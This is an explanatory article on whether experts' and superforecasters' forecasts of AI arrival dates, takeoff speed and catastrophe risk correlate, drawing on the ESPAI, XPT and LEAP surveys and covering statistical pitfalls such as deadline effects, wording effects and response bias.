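# Survey evidence on how AI timeline, takeoff and catastrophe estimates correlate

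## What is being compared, and what a correlation between forecasts means

Researchers have polled experts about the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2009. Four questions recur in these polls and in the public debate around them: when AI will match or pass human ability, how fast it will improve after that, how hard it will be to make it do what people intend, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Commentators often assume that the answers go together, so that someone who expects human-level AI within a few years also expects a sudden jump beyond it, great difficulty making it do what people intend, and a high chance of disaster. A correlation between people's answers to two of these questions partly tests that assumption.

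Forecasts of early arrival, fast improvement and catastrophe could reasonably go together. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger 2022), argued that early arrival and fast improvement both raise the danger because they leave the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. Heninger had suspected that many people first decide how bad the future looks, then answer every specific question from that general impression. Both explanations predict a correlation, so finding one does not show which is right.

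### The four quantities

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as the year by which the forecaster thinks it 50% likely. The research group AI Impacts asks machine learning researchers about two such levels in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), is the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than humans. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt. The researchers forecast FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, even though the two definitions sound nearly equivalent,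 so a correlation found with one date need not hold for the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI about as capable as humans across most work, and each survey gives its own, more precise definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This definition excludes physical work such as plumbing, which HLMI includes.

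The LEAP question also has two steps. Panelists first give the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens. Someone who answers 80% and then gives 2050 as the median year puts only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The year by which they think AGI is 50% likely is later, so their answer of 2050 isn't directly comparable to an unconditional date from another survey.

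Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves, and changes the world, after it reaches roughly human level. AI Impacts reports two ways of measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A one-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but probably not slow by Christiano's test.

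ESPAI uses neither measure. Its respondents estimate how likely it is that AI doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In two further questions, they estimate how likely it is that, two years and thirty years after HLMI, the rate of technological improvement will have risen dramatically, and how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans in all professions.

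Forecasters who build explicit models have to say where the timeline ends and the takeoff begins. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts the time until an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher as timeline, and the time from that researcher to superintelligence as takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as AI that fully automates coding, and superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of boundary matters for correlations because, when AI speeds up AI research, the speed-up counts as a shorter timeline if it comes before the boundary and as a faster takeoff if it comes after.

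Alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make advanced AI pursue what people intend, receives the least coverage of the four. ESPAI summarises computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a highly capable system may follow its instructions to the letter and still miss what people meant by them. It then asks whether this is an important problem, how valuable it is to work on today, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI, on a five-step scale from "much easier" to "much harder". The last question measures only relative difficulty, so a researcher who thinks every open problem in AI is very hard can truthfully answer "as hard".

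P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe catastrophe, but the wording of the outcome and its conditions varies between questions. In one ESPAI question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents also see one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, resulting either from future AI advances at any time, from a human inability to control advanced AI, or from AI advances within the next 100 years. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked about the risk from "unimpeded AI development". A person who expects governments to step in could answer 80% to that question and still think catastrophe unlikely.

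### Reading a correlation coefficient

The usual measure of whether two sets of answers go together is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. For each person, take the distance of their arrival year from the average year and the distance of their risk estimate from the average risk, and multiply the two. Someone with an early date and a high risk contributes a negative product, as does someone with a late date and a low risk. Adding up the products, and scaling by how widely the years and the risks are spread, gives r:

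r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is a person's year, y is that person's risk estimate, and the bars mark averages. **A negative r between arrival year and risk therefore means that sooner goes with riskier.** The sign depends on how the survey put the question. ESPAI asks half its respondents for the year at which HLMI becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half for the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years. For the second half an early expectation shows up as a high probability, so "sooner goes with riskier" becomes a positive r.

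The square of r is the share of the variation in one answer that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. An r of −0.30 accounts for only 9%, so many people still give early dates and low risk, or late dates and high risk. r also doesn't measure how much risk changes per year of delay. Two surveys can both have an r of −0.30 even if a ten-year difference in dates goes with a difference in risk of one percentage point in one survey and fifteen in the other.

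Pearson's r works poorly on dates when some people answer "never". In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100,000,000 years. This doesn't distort the median, but r would depend almost entirely on the risk estimates of the few people who answered "never". Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) avoids this problem by replacing each answer with its place in the order, earliest to latest for dates and lowest to highest for risk, and computing r on those places. "Never" is ranked last among the dates. The coefficient is −1 whenever risk falls consistently as the date gets later, even if the relationship isn't linear. It is usually the better choice for skewed answers like these.

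Both coefficients wobble in small samples. Ronald Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval for r from n people: compute

atanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

and turn the two results back into correlations with tanh, the inverse of atanh. The same formula serves roughly for rank correlations.

| Respondents | Interval if r = −0.10 | Interval if r = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.52 to +0.36 | −0.66 to +0.16 |
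| 50 | −0.37 to +0.18 | −0.53 to −0.02 |
| 100 | −0.29 to +0.10 | −0.47 to −0.11 |
| 500 | −0.19 to −0.01 | −0.38 to −0.22 |

With 50 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 in either direction before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for volunteers who took part because they were already worried, or for respondents who have all read the same blog posts.

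### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Do short timelines go with high P(doom)?" can mean at least four things.

A correlation between forecasts can mean that people who give earlier dates tend to give higher risk estimates. Calculating this respondent-level correlation requires both answers from each person. Published medians are not enough, because a survey with a median date of 2045 and a median risk of 5% could have almost any correlation between the two.

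A correlation between forecasts can mean that groups with earlier average dates have higher average risk estimates, which is a between-group correlation. Suppose members of one group give dates of 2030 or 2040 and risks of 20% or 40%, while members of another give 2060 or 2080 and 2% or 4%, with all four combinations equally common in each group. Dates and risk estimates are then uncorrelated within each group. But the averages are 2035 and 30% for the first group and 2070 and 3% for the second, so pooling the groups at equal size gives an r of −0.81. Two groups can also have identical averages even though dates and risk estimates are clearly correlated within each. Between-group comparisons rest on very few data points. By Fisher's formula, which is crude for samples this small, a correlation of −0.90 across four group averages has a 95% confidence interval from nearly −1 to +0.45.

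Another question is whether a forecaster's own risk estimate would rise if they assumed that AI would come sooner. The answer is a conditional forecast, which surveys have to ask for directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP asked panelists to estimate several risks under specified scenarios of AI progress, to isolate part of the added risk from rapid progress. Forecasters can each believe that earlier AI is more dangerous even if those with earlier dates don't report higher overall risk. Suppose Ann and Ben are both sure that AGI will come eventually. Ann gives an 80% chance that it arrives before 2040, and puts the risk at 12% if it does and 2% if it comes later. Ben gives a 20% chance that it arrives before 2040, and puts the risk at 18% if it does and 8% if it comes later. Each believes that early arrival adds ten percentage points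 of risk, but both report an overall risk of 10% despite their very different timelines.

A correlation across people does not show what happens within a person. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy. People who work faster on mental tests are generally also more accurate, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Likewise, a correlation across forecasters does not show that they collectively believe delay makes AI safer.

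Finally, the question can be whether average risk estimates rose as average dates moved earlier over the years. This is also independent of the other questions. Suppose that after an impressive new system appears, every respondent moves their date ten years earlier and leaves their risk estimate unchanged. The average date moves ten years earlier and the average risk stays the same. The correlation r also stays the same, because each person's date is still the same distance from the average. Both averages can also shift together because the same news affected everyone, or because different people answered the second survey, even if dates and risk estimates are uncorrelated among the respondents in each year.

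### How a deadline creates a correlation

Many risk questions have a closing date, often 2100. If only AGI can cause the catastrophe in question, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100)

and the timeline is already inside the risk estimate. Take two people who agree entirely about how dangerous AGI is, and both put 10% on catastrophe given AGI by 2100. One of them is 95% confident that AGI will arrive by then and the other only 40%. Asked for the risk by 2100, they report 9.5% and 4%. In a survey made up of such people, r between the probability of AGI by 2100 and the reported risk would be exactly +1, without any disagreement about the danger of the technology.

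The size of this effect depends on how much people's AGI timelines differ. Among forecasters who put 95% to 99% on AGI by 2100, the same 10% conditional risk produces reported risks between 9.5% and 9.9%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Among people whose probabilities range from 20% to 95%, it produces reported risks between 2% and 9.5%, so the deadline alone can more than quadruple the reported risk. A lag between AGI and disaster strengthens the effect, because if AGI arrives late, there is less time for a catastrophe before the deadline. Asking about extinction from any cause weakens it, because nuclear war and pandemics add risk that does not depend on when AGI arrives. If a survey also asks for the probability of AGI by the same deadline, dividing the reported risk by that probability gives roughly the conditional risk.

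Deadlines also distort comparisons between published estimates. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions two well-known estimates, both by philosophers, that look low beside others partly because of their deadlines. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and covers one type of scenario. Toby Ord's covers the next 100 years, though he thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would come later.

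Even without a deadline, a question about extinction from future AI advances includes the chance that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives, and people who give very late dates probably give that chance more weight. This built-in link disappears only when the question tells respondents to assume the AI will exist, as the ESPAI question about the long-run effects of HLMI does. A correlation between dates and answers to that question has to come from a belief that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, a third opinion that influences both answers, or the general pessimism that Heninger suspected.

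## Machine learning researchers: the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, about 1,700 researchers gave both a forecast of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and a probability that it will turn out extremely badly. AI Impacts put their anonymised answers online, but nobody seems to have published the correlation between these two estimates. The published evidence is indirect and consists of comparisons between groups of respondents and the mix of hope and fear in individual answers.

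### Who took part and what they saw

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The survey took about 16 minutes, and respondents received $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

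The survey randomly assigned each respondent to forecast the timing of either HLMI or FAOL, and to answer with either years or probabilities. For HLMI, the probabilities were for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Everyone answered the question about HLMI's long-run outcomes, and everyone who reached the end also received one of the three extinction questions. The means below come from the results page of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

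| Question | Who received it | Usable answers | Central answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of HLMI | About two thirds | 1,714 | 50% by 2047 | |
| Date of FAOL | The rest | 774 | 50% by 2116 | |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | Everyone | 2,704 | Median 5% | 9% |
| Extinction from future AI advances | About half | 1,321 | Median 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction from inability to control AI | About a quarter | 661 | Median 10% | 19.4% |
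| Extinction from AI advances within 100 years | About a quarter | 655 | Median 5% | 14.4% |

Grace and colleagues got the two dates by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. A median risk of 5% means that the middle respondent gave 5%, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster, as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains. In the 2022 survey, which had the same median, nearly half the respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more, and 9% put it at 50% or more.

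The random assignment limits which answers can be correlated. Each person who received the HLMI question gave a date and two risk estimates, one that assumes HLMI and one that doesn't. Nobody gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, so the data can't show whether people who expect one early also expect the other early. Nobody answered more than one extinction question.

### How much the wording matters

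Respondents who named years expected HLMI much sooner than those who named probabilities. In the analysis by Grace and colleagues, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. The gap also appears in the raw answers published by Adamczewski (2024) in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting. In those answers, the median respondent who named years thought HLMI would be 50% likely in 20 years, while the other group's median probability for 20 years ahead was only 30%.

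In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) had found the same effect in a 2019 survey of researchers from two of the six venues. They report that naming years made timelines 57% shorter, but they seem to have read a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale directly as a percentage. It converts to about 43%. They ask anyone citing their regressions to mention that none of the significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

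Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI makes a still larger difference, 69 years. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were set up. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people gave dates for four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the survey and found that seven quoted either date, six of which gave only the earlier HLMI date.

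Risk estimates also depend on wording. Human inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median and mean estimates were both higher. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was lower than all three extinction means, even though that question was conditional on HLMI and gave extinction only as an example. This may be because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which made them leave room for the other four.

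These wording effects make a correlation between dates and risk harder to see. The survey assigned wordings at random, so the wording a person got is unrelated to how worried they are. Combining answers to the two forms of the date question therefore adds variation in the dates that is unrelated to the risk estimates, which moves r towards zero.

### The missing coefficient

Grace and colleagues checked whether HLMI dates and outcome estimates varied with gender, region and career stage, but they don't report how the two correlate with each other. The results page doesn't give a correlation coefficient either. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data with open code, but covered only the questions about timing, not those about AI's impact.

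In their 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between forecasts of when HLMI would arrive and forecasts of when nearer milestones, such as an AI-written bestseller, would be reached. But each milestone had only about 36 forecasts, so if they tested the milestones one at a time, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Anyone with the 2023 dataset, which is on the Open Science Framework, could calculate the missing figure. The safest way is to analyse the two forms of the date question separately:

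- For the 875 people who named years, correlate the rank of each person's 50% year with the rank of their probability of an extremely bad outcome.
- For the 837 who named probabilities, use the probability of HLMI within 20 years instead, and reverse the sign before combining the two results.

Ranks matter here because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. In Adamczewski's tables, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI is 20 years, but the mean is 1,310. By Fisher's formula, a correlation of about 0.07 in either direction would be enough to exclude zero in each group, and about 0.05 would be enough in the two combined, so even a very weak relationship could show up in the data.

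Reducing each respondent's answers to a single 50% year would be simpler, but many of those years would be guesses. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, the longest period in the question, their 50% year has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues point out that this type of curve assumes HLMI will eventually arrive.

The extinction questions could be used to test how much a deadline contributes to the correlation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the random assignments were independent. About 800 of the people with usable HLMI dates should therefore have received the general extinction question, and about 400 the version limited to the next 100 years. If the deadline links dates to risk, the correlation should be stronger among the 400. With samples of this size, a difference of about 0.12 between the two correlations would be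 detectable. The averages suggest a modest effect at most, since people who saw the deadline gave a mean of 14.4%, compared with 16.2% for those who didn't, and the medians were the same.

The dataset could also show how consistent people's risk estimates are, because nearly everyone gave two. Inconsistent answers make correlations look weaker. Suppose the two risk estimates are equally noisy measures of one underlying belief and correlate at 0.6. A true correlation of −0.30 between date and risk would then appear as −0.30 × √0.6, or about −0.23, even if people reported their dates perfectly.

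### What the subgroups suggest

The closest published substitute is a comparison between regions. In Grace and colleagues' results, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. They also gave a higher median estimate of extinction risk, 10%, against 5% for both the European and North American groups. But the Asian and North American groups gave the same median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, 5%, and the Asian group gave a higher median for "extremely good" outcomes, 15% against 10%.

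One possible explanation is that Asian graduates think HLMI no more dangerous than others do, but are more confident that it will arrive. This would raise their answers to the extinction questions, but not to the question that takes HLMI as given. This is only a guess. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of the group changes its answer. Asian graduates may also differ in many ways besides their timelines.

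People who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a higher median extinction risk, at 9% against 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. The medians for extremely bad outcomes were again the same, at 5%. Grace and colleagues don't break down HLMI dates by amount of thought, so it isn't clear whether the more worried group also expected HLMI sooner. They note that the direction of cause is also uncertain, since worry may have led some people to think about the subject.

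One much more dramatic figure in the paper is unsafe to use. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. If so, the median for those who had thought a lot must be above 10%, but the next table gives it as 5%. The figures also don't fit the overall results. They imply that about 1,000 of the 1,734 people in the two groups gave more than 10%. Among all 2,704 respondents, only 38%, or about 1,030, gave 10% or more. That would leave only a few dozen such answers among the other 970 people, who presumably had thought about the subject a moderate amount or didn't say.

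Neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among researchers in both industry and academia.

Individual answers about HLMI's long-run effects are more informative about Heninger's suspicion that a general impression of the future drives every specific forecast. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A general impression clearly matters, though, because the published shares imply that nearly 80%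 of those who weren't net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Some of the gap between that figure and the net optimists' 48% is arithmetic, since each person's five probabilities must add up to 100%.

But people also seem to differ in how extreme an outcome they expect, whether good or bad. Women, for example, generally gave less weight than men to both very good and very bad outcomes. Anyone who calculates the missing coefficient should therefore correlate HLMI dates with extremely good outcomes too. If people with early dates gave higher probabilities to both extremes, they would expect higher stakes without necessarily being more pessimistic.

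### Criticism of the survey

Several researchers quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the survey leaned towards alarm. Some suggested that AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism had influenced the questions. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any particular funder because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

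That reply addresses motive, but a survey's questions can be slanted unintentionally. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. His objection is fair when applied to how people quote the results, because a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome *if* HLMI exists isn't a 5% forecast of catastrophe. But the assumption is useful for comparing dates with risk, since it removes the built-in link between the two.

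Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it never specified how AI would cause extinction and was unclear about what the AI could do. AI Impacts partly agrees, listing uncertainty about which "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind among the survey's main weaknesses. It says some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction. Two people who both answer 10% may be thinking of different events, which adds more noise to any correlation.

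Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, but considers them worth collecting because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to accept. She also noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues checked public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that Mitchell was right about seniority. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Seniority and working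 in industry had little effect on risk estimates, so they probably didn't distort the medians much. People in Asia were also slightly less likely to respond, at 84% of the average rate. AI Impacts argues that, given the answers of those who did, a perfectly representative survey would probably have found earlier dates and higher risk.

Public profiles can't show whether worried people were more likely to respond. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors six parts in pictures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter noted that some leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%, and argued that we can learn little about AI researchers in general from a 15% response rate on such a loaded subject. Another replied that worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond for the true share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction to be 20% rather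 than 40%. This commenter thought such a large difference was implausible because the invitation didn't mention risk.

AI Impacts has other evidence against a large bias. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction didn't come up until the third. The best check is to look at people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they probably didn't take part because of strong views about AI risk. Their median estimate of extinction risk was also 5%.

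This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the 5% median, but much weaker evidence about correlation, because a small group can change r while barely moving a median. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines. Suppose dates and risk estimates are uncorrelated within both this 10% and the other 90%, but the 10% give dates one standard deviation earlier on average and risk estimates two standard deviations higher. The correlation for the whole sample would then be about −0.15, and it would be zero if the 10% hadn't responded.

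The bias could also make the survey understate how strongly early dates and high risk go together among researchers in general. This would happen if people were more likely to respond when they either expected AI soon or feared it, because the respondents who weren't afraid would then disproportionately be those with early dates. An analyst could test for the first kind of bias by calculating r with and without the people who had a particular interest in the subject. The second kind is harder to rule out because it depends on the dates and fears of people who never answered.

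## Superforecasters and domain experts: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants worked on their forecasts for months, argued about them in teams and competed for prizes, a much greater effort than AI Impacts asked of the researchers it surveyed. The superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the experts did and thought it much less dangerous. So the group with earlier timelines also gave higher risk estimates, but by most measures the gap in timelines is too small to account for the gap in risk estimates.

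### Who took part and what they could win

Published accounts disagree about how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. In a post for the institute, Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams is almost certainly right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about an AI catastrophe. Only some of the experts specialized in AI. They included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

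According to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, as quoted in comments on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who has spent years among people worried about AI may have picked up both early AI timelines and high risk estimates from them. That alone could produce the difference between the groups, even if neither belief led to the other. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

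The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. They could also win prizes for well-argued written reasons. The tournament had four stages, in which forecasters revised their estimates while working with their teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

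### A large gap in risk and a smaller one in dates

Tournament participants gave separate forecasts for catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, which included a fall in world population below 5,000. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the median answers for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The date question concerned "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

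| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Advanced AI 5% likely by | 2035 | 2029 |
| Advanced AI 50% likely by | 2060 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI 95% likely by | 2120 | 2100 |

Only nine AI experts gave dates, but the median for all the experts who answered, about two dozen, was also 2046. The experts expected advanced AI 14 years sooner than the superforecasters did and put the risk of extinction from it about eight times higher. They were also more worried about everything else. Their median for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, against 1% for the superforecasters. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI.

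### How much of the risk gap the dates could explain

The deadline formula requires each group's probability of AGI by 2100. The XPT had no direct question about this, but participants estimated how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists by a given year. For 2100, the superforecasters' median was 74.8% and the AI experts' was 87%. Using these medians, the risk of extinction given AGI is about 0.5% for the superforecasters (0.38% divided by 74.8%) and 3.4% for the AI experts. This correction reduces the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from 7.9 to 6.8. If the superforecasters had been as confident about AGI as the experts and had changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would have risen from 0.38% to 0.44%.

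This calculation ignores any lag between AGI and extinction. If the lag is decades long, the chance that AGI comes early matters more, and the groups differed more on that chance. The next table repeats the division for several milestones, each time assuming that AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless it reaches the milestone first.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' risk ÷ superforecasters' risk, after correction |
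|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 6.8 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 3.5 |
| AGI by 2070 (asked afterwards) | 13% | 20% | 5.1 |
| World output grows over 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% | 0.9 |
| The same growth question (asked afterwards) | 3% | 5% | 4.7 |

Even if only AGI built before 2050 could do the damage, the experts would still think it three and a half times as dangerous as the superforecasters do. A follow-up survey of participants, which ran until February 2023, defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. This is a far higher bar than "advanced AI". Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, though they had given advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060.

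The tournament's growth question is the exception, because it eliminates the gap. However, that 25% comes from only five AI experts, and when 23 AI experts answered the same question afterwards, their median was 5%. AI could also kill everyone without a year of record growth beforehand, in which case the division makes no sense. Still, the two groups may have disagreed less about when AI would match human abilities than about whether it would then transform the world. One superforecaster who took part guessed that about half the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

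These figures are all rough, because each divides one median by another and the two answers came partly from different people. Asking for the conditional estimate directly is better. When the later survey told participants to assume AGI by 2070, the median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%, still a sixfold gap.

### From groups to individual forecasters

As with the AI Impacts survey, nobody seems to have published the correlation between individual forecasters' dates and their risk estimates. Anyone could calculate it from the anonymised forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, but the result would be imprecise because at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts gave dates for advanced AI. By Fisher's formula, the 95% interval would exclude zero only if r reached about 0.34 among the superforecasters or about 0.40 among the experts. Pooling the two groups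 would lower the threshold to about 0.26, but the pooled r would partly reflect the difference between them.

There is plenty of variation to explain, because individual estimates differed by far more than the factor of eight between the two medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for AI extinction by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%. One superforecaster started the tournament with a 21.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, compared with a superforecaster median of 0.0001%.

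Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%, though a single revision could cause that rise in a group of nine. As the superforecasters' dates converged, they could explain less of the huge spread in the group's risk estimates.

The institute did report that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A belief in early AGI seems unlikely to explain much of that correlation. Heninger's explanation, general pessimism, could account for it, but so could a habit of using larger numbers for unlikely events. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages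 and gave different examples. Forecasters are presumably less suggestible than the public, but the institute hadn't tested them in the same way.

Participants' near-term expectations, however, seem to have had little to do with their estimates of risk. The report found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. They think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more when their forecasts won't be tested soon. The pattern could also come from honest differences, since forecasters have much more room to disagree about the next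 eight decades than about the next few years.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this skill gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The top fifth of AI experts put catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. The institute considers it plausible that people with this skill also predict the distant future more accurately, in which case their lower estimates deserve more weight.

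That finding calls for caution. The superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Part of the link may also be mechanical. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's estimates, as people do when they assume that everyone thinks as they do. Someone whose own estimate is 30% and who makes this mistake will miss a median of 0.38% by a wide margin, while someone at 0.1% will hardly miss it.

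### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project to find out why people disagreed so much. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, all of whom had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. The researchers also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%. They found this group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The two camps argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

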